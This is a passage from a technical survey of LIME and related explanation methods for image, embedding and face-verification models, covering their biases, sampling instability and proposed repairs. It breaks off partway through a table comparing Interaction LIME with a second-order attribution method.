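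In the equally weighted fit, each additional region that could replace the others halves their coefficients. LIME therefore tends to underrate a background that fills many regions when any part of it is enough for the model. A compact object or a small stamp is not underrated in this way if it fits into one region. This bias is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because backgrounds are a common kind of shortcut.

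Like the pieces of the dog, the snow regions would get the same coefficients if the classifier needed all six. Garreau and Mardaoui studied this case with a detector that responds only if every part of a shape is visible. When the shape spans *p* regions, their wide-kernel formula gives each a coefficient of 1/2^(*p*−1). (Their text has 1/2^*p*, which conflicts with their own result of 1 for a shape inside a single region.)

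Someone who looks only at the top region would see fur and might conclude that the model recognizes the animal. The usual map of the top five regions would show the fur and four patches of snow. If it marked them all in the same colour, the user could not tell that snow as a whole matters nine times as much as fur. If four other regions each had a small independent effect of 0.05, the top five would contain no snow.

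The low R² is a sign that the surrogate has missed something, but it does not identify the missing feature. Hiding all six snow regions at once does, because the score falls from 1.0 to 0.1. This test takes only one query, but the user must already suspect that the snow matters.

### Why repeated runs disagree

The explanation in the snow example also depends on chance. Only one sample in 64 hides all six snow regions, so a run of 1,000 samples contains about 16 that reveal the model's dependence on snow. With 100 samples, about one run in five contains none, and snow then seems irrelevant.

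Some runs use few samples because every sample requires a query to the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, explained an InceptionV3 network's label "Bernese mountain dog" and found that computing time rose in proportion to the number of samples. In their setup, a 20-second limit allowed about 100 samples, and three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different regions of the same photograph. Sampling error generally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

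The same problem occurs with tabular data. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a 30-feature breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

Some disagreement between runs is harmless. The six snow regions have equal coefficients in the limit, so the four that join the fur in the top five are random. Two such lists would share about 3.7 regions on average, though both would describe the model equally well. A low Jaccard index can therefore result from a tie between regions as well as from an unreliable estimate.

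The LIME package lets users fix the random seed. Every run then draws the same samples, which hides the sampling error without reducing it.

### When the kernel is too narrow

Narrowing the kernel to make the explanation more local can fail, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) show in *S-LIME*. They explained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on a dataset of wines. With a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

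The zeros arise because LIME draws its samples first and weights them afterwards. Narrowing the kernel therefore only reduces the weight of distant samples, without adding closer ones. Eventually nearly all the weight rests on the original input, which a constant can fit perfectly.

The regression penalty makes the problem worse when the total sample weight is small. By default, the image package uses ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss and so pulls them towards zero. For one region considered alone and present in half the samples, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by *W*/(*W* + 4), where *W* is the total weight of the samples. A thousand samples with weights near 0.5 give a factor of 0.99, so the penalty has little effect. If the weights add up to only 0.001, the factor is 0.00025, which shrinks the coefficient almost to zero.

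Whether a kernel is too narrow depends on the distance measure as well as the width. Tan and colleagues used a width of 0.25, which they call LIME's default for images, but combined it with Euclidean distance. For an image with 20 regions, their formula gives a weight of about 10^−70 to a sample with ten hidden regions and about 10^−7 to a sample with one hidden region. With the LIME package's cosine distance and the same width, these weights would be 0.50 and 0.995.

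They tested LIME's stability by running it with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet images and comparing the 20 highest-ranked regions. At a width of 0.25, the average Jaccard index was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, and R² was close to zero. The kernel was far too narrow at this width, so these figures probably exaggerate the instability of LIME with cosine distance. At a width of 5, where typical weights were about 0.45, removing the kernel or the penalty made little difference to stability.

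### Four repairs and what they gained

Gaudel and colleagues propose Smoothed LIME (s-LIME), which blends each region with black instead of showing or hiding it completely. A visibility of 0.9 means 90% original and 10% black. s-LIME draws each region's visibility at random between 1 − σ and 1, so a small σ produces samples close to the original. It gives all samples equal weight. As σ approaches zero, each coefficient approaches the rate at which the score changes when that region starts to fade, provided the model is smooth.

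Each method used the width that gave it the best average R². On CIFAR-10, R² rose from 0.55 with LIME to 0.84 with Smoothed LIME for the AlexNet network, and from 0.50 to 0.69 for VGG16. On MNIST (handwritten digits), it rose from 0.58 to 0.80 for AlexNet but did not improve for VGG16 (0.57 with LIME and 0.56 with Smoothed LIME). Each method's R² is measured on its own samples, and a smooth model is easier to fit on slightly darkened images than on images with half their regions missing. Stronger evidence comes from tabular data, using a logistic regression whose important features were known. On the Compas dataset, Smoothed LIME recovered all of these features, while LIME recovered 52%.

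The method works less well for showing what would happen if a region were removed. Snow that is slightly darkened is still recognizable as snow, so the output of a model that depends on it may hardly change. Garreau and Mardaoui note that gradients can become very small when a network is confident in its prediction, and confident predictions are often the ones people want explained. For decision trees, whose output changes only in steps, Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow width makes every coefficient zero. They also found that the best width could differ between inputs by a factor of more than 100.

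Tan and colleagues' GLIME also builds locality into the sampling. One of its several versions, GLIME-Binomial, still shows or hides whole regions, but shows each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and drops the kernel. Tan and colleagues prove that it converges to the same coefficients as LIME with their Euclidean kernel, and that it needs exponentially fewer samples to guarantee a given accuracy. At a width of 0.25, they report stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

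At this width, the formula gives each region a probability of about 0.9999999 of staying visible. For an image with 60 regions, the chance that any of 1,024 samples hides a region is below 1%. If the experiment followed the formula, most runs used only the original photograph, and the headline Jaccard index of 0.998 reflects agreement between fits that had no information about any region. At a width of 0.5, about one region in 55 is hidden, so the samples are both local and informative, and the index was 0.77. At a width of 5, the probability of staying visible is 0.51, close to that of ordinary LIME. The index was 0.66, which means the top 20 regions from two runs had about 16 in common.

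GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the image and needs no replacement value. Its index was about 0.91 at every width with 1,024 samples. However, GLIME-Gauss measures sensitivity to noise, which may differ from the effect of removing a region. In a small study, ten participants rated GLIME above LIME for matching their understanding of correct predictions (3.37 against 2.96 out of 5) and for helping them understand wrong ones (3.42 against 2.33). Neither rating measures whether the explanations matched the model.

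Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME stands for Stabilized-LIME and is unrelated to blending. It applies when LIME selects a few features one by one, always adding the feature most strongly correlated with the remaining error. Before accepting a feature, Stabilized-LIME tests whether it would probably beat the runner-up again on fresh samples. If the test fails, the program calculates how many samples it needs, draws them and starts again. If the test statistic is one third of the required size, the program needs nine times as many samples. The user sets an upper limit because two equally important features could otherwise keep the program running forever.

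In the breast cancer case, the Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.59 to 0.85 with a limit of 10,000 samples. For a network that predicts sepsis from patient records, the index for lists of one to five features ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 with LIME and from 0.78 to 1.0 with Stabilized-LIME. The limit for Stabilized-LIME here was 100,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for LIME. Zhou and colleagues did not test images, where that many queries to a large network could require a lot of computation.

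BayLIME, from Zhao and colleagues, uses outside information instead of more samples. The user supplies a prior (a set of coefficients expected before the run) and chooses its weight. The result is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate from the new samples. If the prior counts as 200 samples and the run adds the equivalent of 50, the prior gets 80% of the weight.

With an informative prior, BayLIME's repeated runs agreed more closely and the kernel width mattered less, because the prior is the same in every run and does not depend on the kernel. Without one, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME. Zhao and colleagues also tested networks with a backdoor, a pattern planted in training that makes the model give a wrong label. They took the prior from a tool that estimates where the pattern is, then measured how much the highlighted area overlapped the true pattern, the known cause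 of the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. BayLIME raised the overlap only slightly, from 0.385 to 0.406 for one type of backdoor and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other.

### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

Removing sampling error does not change the regions, the replacement value, the kernel or the linear form, which can also make an explanation differ from the model. In the snow example, Stabilized-LIME would quickly confirm that fur ranks first, because the gap between 0.1 and 0.028 is easy to detect. It would then use its remaining samples comparing six equal patches of snow.

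BayLIME could produce the wrong ranking more consistently. One prior that Zhao and colleagues use is the average of LIME's explanations for similar inputs. If snow also fills several regions in those images, the prior underrates it, and repeated runs give similar rankings because they share the prior's error. Zhao and colleagues warn that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

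Tan and colleagues also compared LIME explanations made with six replacement values: five plain colours and the region's average colour. The Jaccard index for the single most important region stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, since LIME was also unstable in their other tests. More samples cannot remove the rest, because the explanations converge to a different result for each replacement value. With average-colour replacement, for example, the duck's lake gets a coefficient of zero in every run.

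## Explaining a classifier built on an embedding

Developers often build an image classifier by freezing a pretrained encoder's parameters and training only a small head on its embeddings. This takes far less data and computation than training a whole network. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier is an early example. The embedding typically has several hundred coordinates, and the calculations below assume 512.

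A user with access to the embedding can fit the surrogate on either the embedding or the image. A surrogate fitted on the embedding treats the head alone as the black box, uses altered vectors as the perturbed samples, and has one coefficient per coordinate. A surrogate fitted on the image treats the encoder and head together as the black box and has one coefficient per region.

### Fitting the surrogate on the coordinates

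Perturbing the embedding instead of the image avoids the need for superpixels and replacement values. LIME's tabular mode can treat the embedding as a table row with 512 columns. It changes the numbers at random, and the classifier head scores each altered vector.

A user learns nothing about snow or fur from a surrogate coefficient of 0.03 for coordinate 217. The coordinates are also an arbitrary way to describe the embedding. If someone rotated the embedding space and the head's weights to match, the classifier would give every image the same score, but the coefficients would all be different. Shortening the list of coefficients does not help. LIME's tabular explanations have ten features by default, which would account for only 2% of the total if all 512 coordinates mattered equally.

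Correlated coordinates make the coefficients even harder to interpret. Sokol and colleagues recommend using a linear surrogate to measure importance only if the features share a scale and are "reasonably" independent. Suppose two coordinates, *a* and *b*, are equal in every real image, and the head computes 3*b* − 2*a*. For real images this equals *a*, so the score rises whenever *a* rises. The surrogate is fitted by varying *a* and *b* separately, so its coefficient for *a* is −2. That coefficient correctly describes the head's formula, but in real images *a* never rises without *b*.

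Adding independent noise to an embedding produces vectors that the encoder would never output. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimates that describing where real embeddings lie takes 16 numbers for a 512-number face embedding and 19 for a ResNet embedding of the same size. If real embeddings lie near a 19-dimensional surface, about 96% of the squared length of independent noise points away from that surface. Most of the samples land in a region that the classifier head's training never covered.

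The exact dimensions are uncertain. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) shows that common estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions and do not track the true dimension of a network's layers. But Gong and colleagues also compressed the ResNet embeddings from 512 numbers to 19 and correctly classified 77.0% of images from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 83.4% using the full embeddings. This supports the weaker claim that real embeddings fill only a small part of the space.

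A linear surrogate also has 513 unknowns, including the constant, so a fit to fewer than 513 samples has no unique solution without a penalty. If a linear fit can account for half of the variation in the head's scores and all coordinates matter equally, the typical error in a coefficient is about as large as the coefficient itself with 1,000 samples. With 5,000, the default for tabular data, it is about a third as large. The need for more samples is the easiest difficulty to overcome, because a small head can score millions of vectors quickly without rerunning the encoder.

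### Why the kernel fails in 512 dimensions

More samples do not make the explanation local. In LIME's source file *lime tabular*, a sample at distance *d* from the input gets the weight

π = √exp(−d²/w²) = exp(−d²/(2w²))

where the default width *w* is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. For 512 columns, *w* is about 17.

Suppose the program adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate of the embedding. The squared distance from the original embedding is then the sum of 512 squared noise terms, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so it has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √1024, or 32. A sample whose squared distance equals the mean gets a weight of exp(−512/576), or 0.41. The weight is 0.43 if the squared distance is one standard deviation below the mean and 0.39 if it is one above.

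With few columns, the same formula does separate near samples from far ones:

| Coordinates | Kernel width | Middle 90% of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.07 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| 512 | 17.0 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

Among 5,000 samples in 512 dimensions, the closest would typically be about 20 units from the original embedding and the farthest about 25. As with images, narrowing the kernel does not help. At a width of 3, a typical sample would have a weight of about 4 × 10^−13, compared with 1 for the original.

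By default, the software takes the explanation further from the input by replacing each coordinate with a yes-or-no feature that records whether the sample's value falls in the same quartile of the training data as the original value. In a typical sample, about 384 of the 512 features then differ from the original, and nearly all sample weights lie between 0.50 and 0.53.

If the user turns off the quartiles but keeps the other defaults, the program centres its noise on the mean of the training data instead of the embedding being explained. The kernel should correct for this, but in 512 dimensions it moves the weighted centre of the samples only 1/289 of the way from the mean to the embedding. Every image would get nearly the same explanation, which describes how the head behaves around an average embedding.

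Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, attribute this failure to a general property of high-dimensional data. As the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest. LIME applies the kernel before it selects features, so keeping only a few features in the final explanation does not prevent the problem. When Visani and colleagues ran LIME on a credit-scoring model with 100 variables, the model predicted well, but LIME gave many variables small coefficients and made almost all of them look equally important.

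The credit example does not show that the kernel alone flattened the coefficients, because correlated variables or too few samples could also have done so. A fit with equal weights would still recover the coefficients of a linear model, so losing locality matters only if the model is nonlinear.

LEMON, another variant of LIME, samples directly from the neighbourhood, as GLIME does. It picks a random direction and then a random distance within a chosen radius. In tests on artificial models, LIME's coefficients became unreliable at around 10 to 20 features, while LEMON's stayed close to the correct ones. On three tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, LEMON's surrogates averaged about half the error of LIME's. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines this kind of sampling with a nonlinear surrogate, which can also follow a curved boundary between classes.

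LEMON lets a user set the distance, but sampled distances barely vary in 512 dimensions. If LEMON draws points uniformly from a ball, half of them lie in the outermost 0.14% of the radius. The surrogate then describes the head at one distance from the embedding, and the user has to decide which distance is meaningful. The directions are still random, so most of each step leads away from real embeddings.

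An image generator can keep the samples closer to real images. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) introduces ABELE, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs it. ABELE creates neighbours of that vector, discards those that a second network rates as unrealistic, turns the rest back into images and runs the classifier on them. It deliberately includes neighbours that the classifier puts in a different class. Using the short vector avoids sampling in hundreds of dimensions, but a shortcut that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, such as a faint scanner mark, will be missing from all the samples.

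### When the head is linear

The head is often a linear model, which computes *w*·*z* + *b* from an embedding *z*, with weights *w* and a constant *b*. These weights are the coefficients that a linear surrogate is meant to estimate, and anyone with access to the head can read them exactly. A user who can only submit vectors and collect raw scores can find them by solving a system of equations from 513 suitable queries, if the embedding has 512 dimensions.

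Explaining a probability instead of a raw score makes little difference. For a two-class logistic regression that gives probability *p*, the slope along coordinate *i* is *p*(1 − *p*)*wᵢ*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every coordinate, so their relative importance does not change. A coordinate's contribution to one image's raw score can also be computed without a surrogate, as *wᵢ*(*zᵢ* − *mᵢ*), where *mᵢ* is the coordinate's average over the training data. These contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the score of the average embedding.

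A surrogate can therefore only reproduce known numbers with added sampling error, but it could be informative for a nonlinear head, such as a small neural network. In both cases, the user still has a list of unnamed coordinates.

### Fitting the surrogate on image regions

Fitting on image regions gives an explanation that people can look at, and it covers the encoder as well as the head. Hiding a region usually changes all 512 coordinates, and the head turns these changes into a single change in score. For a linear head and a very wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui's difference of means becomes

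βⱼ = w · (mean embedding with region *j* visible − mean embedding with it hidden)

The difference in parentheses is a vector of 512 numbers, which could contain information about the region's colour, its texture and the object in it. The product with *w* reduces this vector to one number, so the map cannot separate these properties. If the colour of a reddish patch of skin added 0.4 to the score and its texture subtracted 0.4, the patch would seem irrelevant, although the classifier used both.

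*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) raises the same problem about tests that hide the region an explanation refers to. A "snake body" and its "scaly texture" occupy nearly the same pixels, so neither the coefficient nor such a test can separate them.

The encoder also processes the replacement values, so missingness bias can enter the embedding and affect the score even if the head is simple.

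### From coordinates to named directions

Several methods look for directions in the embedding space that correspond to properties people can name. Moving along a direction changes many coordinates at once in fixed proportions. If one direction corresponds to redness, a user can measure how the classifier's score changes along it. This gives the user information about the effect of colour that they couldn't get from an image region or a single coordinate.

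The change from LIME can be small. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) describes LIME-ATT, which samples vectors from an autoencoder's compressed space and uses models called annotators to estimate user-named attributes for each vector. It then fits LIME's linear surrogate to these attributes, giving more weight to vectors close to the original. It does not need to select among the attributes because there are few of them. But if the classifier relies on a shortcut that the user did not list, the surrogate cannot give that shortcut a coefficient and may instead give one to an attribute that usually accompanies it. An annotator's mistakes also become part of the explanation.

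#### Concept vectors

A concept activation vector is named after the concept shown in a set of example images. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, computes their embeddings, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for "striped" rises fastest. TCAV then measures the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the class score.

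Different random pictures give different vectors. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) analyses this variation mathematically and experimentally. It finds that a modest number of random pictures, spread over several independent runs, is enough for stable TCAV scores. The number needed depends on the network, the layer and software details such as the solver and the regularization, so a number that works in one setup may not work in another.

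These results concern stability, but a stable vector can still represent something other than the concept it is named after. If every example of "water" is blue, the vector for water will partly point towards blue. A head that relies on blue and ignores water will then seem to rely on water. Using more random pictures does not correct this, because the problem is in the concept examples.

TCAV also counts only the direction of the effect. With a linear head, a step along the vector changes the raw score by the same amount for every image, so the TCAV score is 100% if that change is positive and 0% otherwise. A property with a tiny influence can therefore get the same 100% score as one that decides the prediction.

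#### Sparse autoencoder features

A researcher who uses concept vectors has to guess which concepts to test. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own directions from a large set of embeddings, and names come afterwards. It writes each embedding **x** as

**x** = Σ aᵢ**v**ᵢ + **b** + **ε**

Each **v**ᵢ is a learned direction, or feature, and most of the activations aᵢ are zero on any one image. The vector **b** is constant, and **ε** is the part of the embedding that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

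Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained such autoencoders on CLIP, a model that compares images and texts in a shared embedding space. Each autoencoder had 30,000 features, at most 64 of which were active on any one image. They estimated a feature's importance by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. The product approximates how much the score would fall if the activation were zero.

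They tested the estimate on 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They switched features off in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the score fell, then started with every feature off and restored them in the same order. Among six ways of ranking features, theirs made the score fall and recover fastest. It did better than Logit Lens, a common technique that compares a feature's direction with the text embedding but ignores how active the feature is on the image. This is good evidence that the estimate predicts the effect of switching features off, but the test did not involve the features' names.

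To name a feature, Dreyer and colleagues collected the images that activated it most and used a second CLIP model to find the best-matching label in a fixed list. Most of the 17,455 features active often enough to analyse had low clarity, meaning that their top images did not look much alike, so many of the names are poor. More strongly activated features tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75. The features received 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation.

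Naming features can fail in several ways. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the second CLIP model may have its own spurious correlations and trouble with ambiguous language. If it confuses the same two properties as the first model, the label will hide the confusion. The images that activate a feature most strongly may also differ from the ordinary images on which it contributes to a prediction. The classifier can also rely on information in **ε**, which cannot be named because no feature represents it.

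The method did find a shortcut in a linear head, which treated red as a sign that a skin lesion was not melanoma, a skin cancer. Dreyer and colleagues trained the head to separate melanoma from other lesions using embeddings from a medical version of CLIP. Two of the most influential features responded to a red or pink hue in the background. As they increased the amount of red in the test images, accuracy on melanoma images fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the others rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

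This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers changed the property in the images themselves. Superpixels handle a red hue badly, as they do the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example. The two features accounted for only 4.9% and 2.8% of the total relevance on average, so someone who looked only for large values might have ignored them.

Dreyer and colleagues then trained a new head on embeddings with random changes along the red direction. Adding red now lowered its melanoma accuracy by about 5 percentage points instead of 21. The "red hue" feature also began to count in favour of melanoma, which they consider valid if the feature responds to redness in the lesion. Its name doesn't specify where the redness is.

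#### Text directions

Yamauchi and colleagues' method, FaithTrace, takes written descriptions and tests how strongly each affects a classifier's prediction. It works on classifiers that have never processed text. To connect the classifier's embedding to language, it first trains a linear map, plus a constant, that converts the classifier's embedding of an image into an approximation of CLIP's embedding of the same image.

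For each prediction, a language model writes 100 short descriptions from the class name, and a vision-language model writes another 30 after receiving the image as well. FaithTrace turns each description into the direction in the classifier's embedding space that most quickly increases the image's similarity to the text. It then calculates how fast the class score rises along this direction:

influence = ∇g(z) · v

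Here ∇g(z) is the rate of change of the class score with each coordinate, and *v* is the text's direction, scaled to length 1. The descriptions with the highest influence become the explanation.

The comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images used the same candidate descriptions for every method. Text-To-Concept picks the description most similar to the image, and TEXTER picks the one most similar to a synthetic picture of the features behind the decision. The table gives the results for the top description on ResNet-50.

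| Method | Average influence | Share with negative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.041 | 86% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 4% |

FaithTrace was almost certain to do better in this comparison because it selects descriptions by the same influence score used to grade them. A second test, which moved the embedding by up to 32% of its length, also favoured FaithTrace, but it moved the embedding along the same text directions. Both tests show that similarity to an image is a poor guide to influence, but they don't establish that a direction represents what its text describes. Yamauchi and colleagues generated images to illustrate some of the directions, and "perched on rock" produced rock-like textures, but this evidence is limited to a few examples.

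Most of the random descriptions had a negative influence, even though the two models generated them to fit the predicted class. This raises a doubt about the directions. Yamauchi and colleagues take negative values to mean that a description does not support the prediction. But when an image already fits its class well, moving its embedding towards almost any short text may lower the score. A negative influence would then not show that the model does not use the property.

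A text can also appear influential because it is related to one the classifier relies on. Suppose a linear head relies only on the direction for "wetland", and the direction for "wading bird" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it because the two often appear together. "Wading bird" then gets 80% of the influence of "wetland", even though the head does not use it separately. If the descriptions do not include "wetland", "wading bird" may rank first.

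Even when a property is named correctly, its influence describes how the score would change if the image became more like the text. The image may lack that property, in which case the property cannot have contributed to the score. This is a concern here because 100 of the 130 descriptions come from a model that never received the image.

In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat" as its top description, while the other methods gave "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Most training images of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the error. This explanation is plausible and more useful than the alternatives, but the researchers did not replace the jay's background and check whether the label changed.

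## Explaining the similarity of two embeddings

Many systems use embeddings without a classifier head. A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, an image search engine ranks pictures by their likeness to a query, and CLIP measures how well a caption fits an image. Each computes two embeddings, *a* and *b*, and compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

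The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A face verification system accepts two images as showing the same person if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold.

LIME can explain the similarity between two embeddings because it only needs a score for each perturbed sample. The user replaces the class probability with the similarity and leaves the other steps unchanged. But a similarity has two inputs, so the meaning of the explanation also depends on what the user chooses to compare a perturbed photograph with: its own original, the other photograph in the pair, or perturbed copies of the other photograph.

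### Comparing a face with its own original

A deployed face verification system has to handle people who were not in its training data, and the network's classifier head does not cover them. *An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the head and applies LIME to the cosine similarity between a face's embedding and the embeddings of its perturbed copies. A superpixel gets a large coefficient if hiding it moves the embedding far from the original.

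The method divided each face into 75 superpixels and made 1,000 copies, blacking out each superpixel with a probability of 60%. It then smoothed the resulting map and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. The two networks were ResNet-50 and the much smaller MobileNetV2, with 3.5 million parameters. Both were trained to identify people, first on about 3.2 million photographs of 35,016 people and then on 3.1 million photographs of 8,631 people. The main test set had 11,040 photographs of 368 other people in frontal, three-quarter and profile views.

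On average, the nose and the area between the eyes had the most influence on both networks, and importance declined towards the edge of the picture. For people in the training data, ordinary LIME maps of the class probability highlighted the same areas on average. This agreement suggests that the similarity can replace the probability as LIME's target. The agreement does not show that either map is faithful, because both use the same superpixels and replace them with black.

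Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues also removed the most important pixels and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Removing fewer than 2% of the pixels raised the rate from 3.75% to 5.61% for MobileNetV2 and from 3.84% to 5.17% for ResNet-50. Removing the same number of random pixels raised it less. The highlighted areas therefore matter for verification, but scattered pixels are a weak control for a connected patch. Removing a patch of the same size elsewhere on the face would be a fairer comparison. Removing a fixed patch over everyone's nose would also be fairer, and would show whether the individual maps add anything to the average one.

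These maps do not depend on the second photograph, so they cannot explain why a particular pair matched. Suppose a network's embedding has two coordinates, one for the nose and one for the eyes, and hiding either feature sets its coordinate to zero. One photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). In a second photograph of the same person, a scarf covers the nose, and the embedding is (0, 1). The table shows what happens when LIME hides parts of the first photograph.

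| Hidden part | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Nose | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Eyes | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The nose seems more important than the eyes when the masked photograph is compared with the original, but when it is compared with the second photograph, the eyes account for the whole match and hiding the nose increases the similarity. A map based on the original shows what the embedding encodes about a face, which may be useful, but a user who wants to know why the system accepted this pair needs the comparison with the second photograph.

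### Comparing it with the other face

Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, make this comparison without a surrogate. They slide a black square across a 112 × 112 pixel face image, five pixels at a time, and record how each position changes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two embeddings. They mark the covered area as similar to the other face if the distance grows and as dissimilar if it shrinks. They do this with squares 7, 14 and 28 pixels wide and average the maps. By their formula, this takes 1,058 altered copies per face, about as many as Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues use for LIME.

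They propose three versions. The first compares each covered copy of a face with the intact other face. The second compares it with all the covered copies of the other face and averages the distances. The third covers the same position in both faces, so both get the same map, and this version works best for aligned frontal photographs. Knoche and Rigoll found that the first two versions could mark different parts of a face as similar, which made the maps hard to interpret.

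The researchers tested the version that covers both faces by copying the eyes, half of the face, or one eye and the mouth from one face into the same place in the other. The maps marked the copied parts as similar and the rest as dissimilar, although the effect was weak for the eye and mouth. This kind of test is useful because the researchers know which parts match, but they used only three pairs. The maps also changed with the size and colour of the covering square. Because the method covers one area at a time, it can miss redundant evidence, such as the snow in the wolf example.

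In *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) compared six methods on ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model. They removed or added pixels in order of importance and measured verification accuracy, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table gives their results on LFW, a standard set of face photographs. MinusPlus and CorrRISE also alter parts of the face, while xSSAB and FGGB, the paper's own method, use gradients.

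| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 35.82 | 80.76 |
| MinusPlus | 29.64 | 83.28 |
| Knoche and Rigoll | 25.73 | 86.79 |
| xSSAB | 25.98 | 84.49 |
| CorrRISE | 24.51 | 86.80 |
| FGGB | 24.18 | 86.28 |

LIME also had the worst deletion score on two other datasets, one with large pose differences and one with large age differences. However, Lu and colleagues used a version of LIME from the MinusPlus code, so the result does not directly apply to Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues' version.

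FGGB treats the cosine similarity as a sum with one term per embedding coordinate. It subtracts an equal share of the acceptance threshold from each term, then uses each result to weight a map of the pixels that affect that coordinate. When the weighted maps are added together, the positive values form a similarity map and the negative values form a dissimilarity map, which can explain a rejection. The LIME version in the comparison produces no dissimilarity map.

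### Why single-region effects cannot express a match

All these methods give each region of a face a single number. That number can show that a region mattered, but not which part of the other input the region matched. The problem is easiest to see when one of the inputs is a caption.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the caption mentions both. A model adds 0.5 to the similarity if the dog and the word "dog" are both visible, and another 0.5 if the cat and the word "cat" are both visible. LIME hides each of these four items half the time and fits one coefficient to each. Showing the dog adds 0.5 only when the word "dog" is also visible, which is half the time, so the dog's coefficient is 0.25. The other three items get the same coefficient.

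Now suppose another model matches "cat" with the dog and "dog" with the cat. The surrogate's four coefficients for this model are also 0.25. Its R² is 0.67 for both models, better than many of the LIME fits on real networks discussed earlier, yet the explanation does not show whether a match is correct.

The models differ in which items' effects depend on each other. In the correct model, hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.5 when the word "dog" is visible and doesn't change it when the word is hidden. The difference between these two effects, 0.5, is the interaction between the dog and its word. The interaction between the dog and the word "cat" is zero, because hiding the dog has the same effect whether or not "cat" is visible. In the other model, the dog's interaction is zero with "dog" and 0.5 with "cat".

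### Interaction LIME

Joukovsky and colleagues proposed Interaction LIME in 2023 to capture such pairs. It hides parts of the image and the caption at the same time and fits a bilinear surrogate, which has a weight for every pair of image patch and caption token:

φ(zᵃ, zᵇ) = Σ Wᵢⱼ zᵃᵢ zᵇⱼ + c

Here *zᵃᵢ* is 1 if patch *i* is visible, *zᵇⱼ* is 1 if token *j* is visible, and *c* is a constant. Each weight *Wᵢⱼ* counts only when patch *i* and token *j* are both visible. In the example, the surrogate can fit the correct model's scores exactly by giving a weight of 0.5 to each true match and zero to the other two pairs.

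The drawback is that the surrogate has many weights. A common version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, divides an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so the surrogate has 1,960 weights for a caption of ten tokens and 5,880 for a caption of 30.

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) compared Interaction LIME with their own method. No code was available for Interaction LIME, so they reimplemented it with settings close to the original ones. Their implementation draws 1,000 samples and hides each patch and token with a probability of 0.3, replacing patches with the image's mean and tokens with padding. It gives more weight to samples whose embeddings stay close to the originals.

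Their own method extends integrated gradients to two inputs instead of fitting a surrogate. It gives a value for each pair of patch and token.

They then removed or added the highest-ranked parts of one input and left the other intact. The table gives the area under the resulting curve of similarity scores for a CLIP model they had fine-tuned on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Test | Interaction LIME | Moeller and colleagues | Random order |
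|---|---|---|---|
| Remove image patches (lower is better) | 83.43 | 65.94 | 85.04 |
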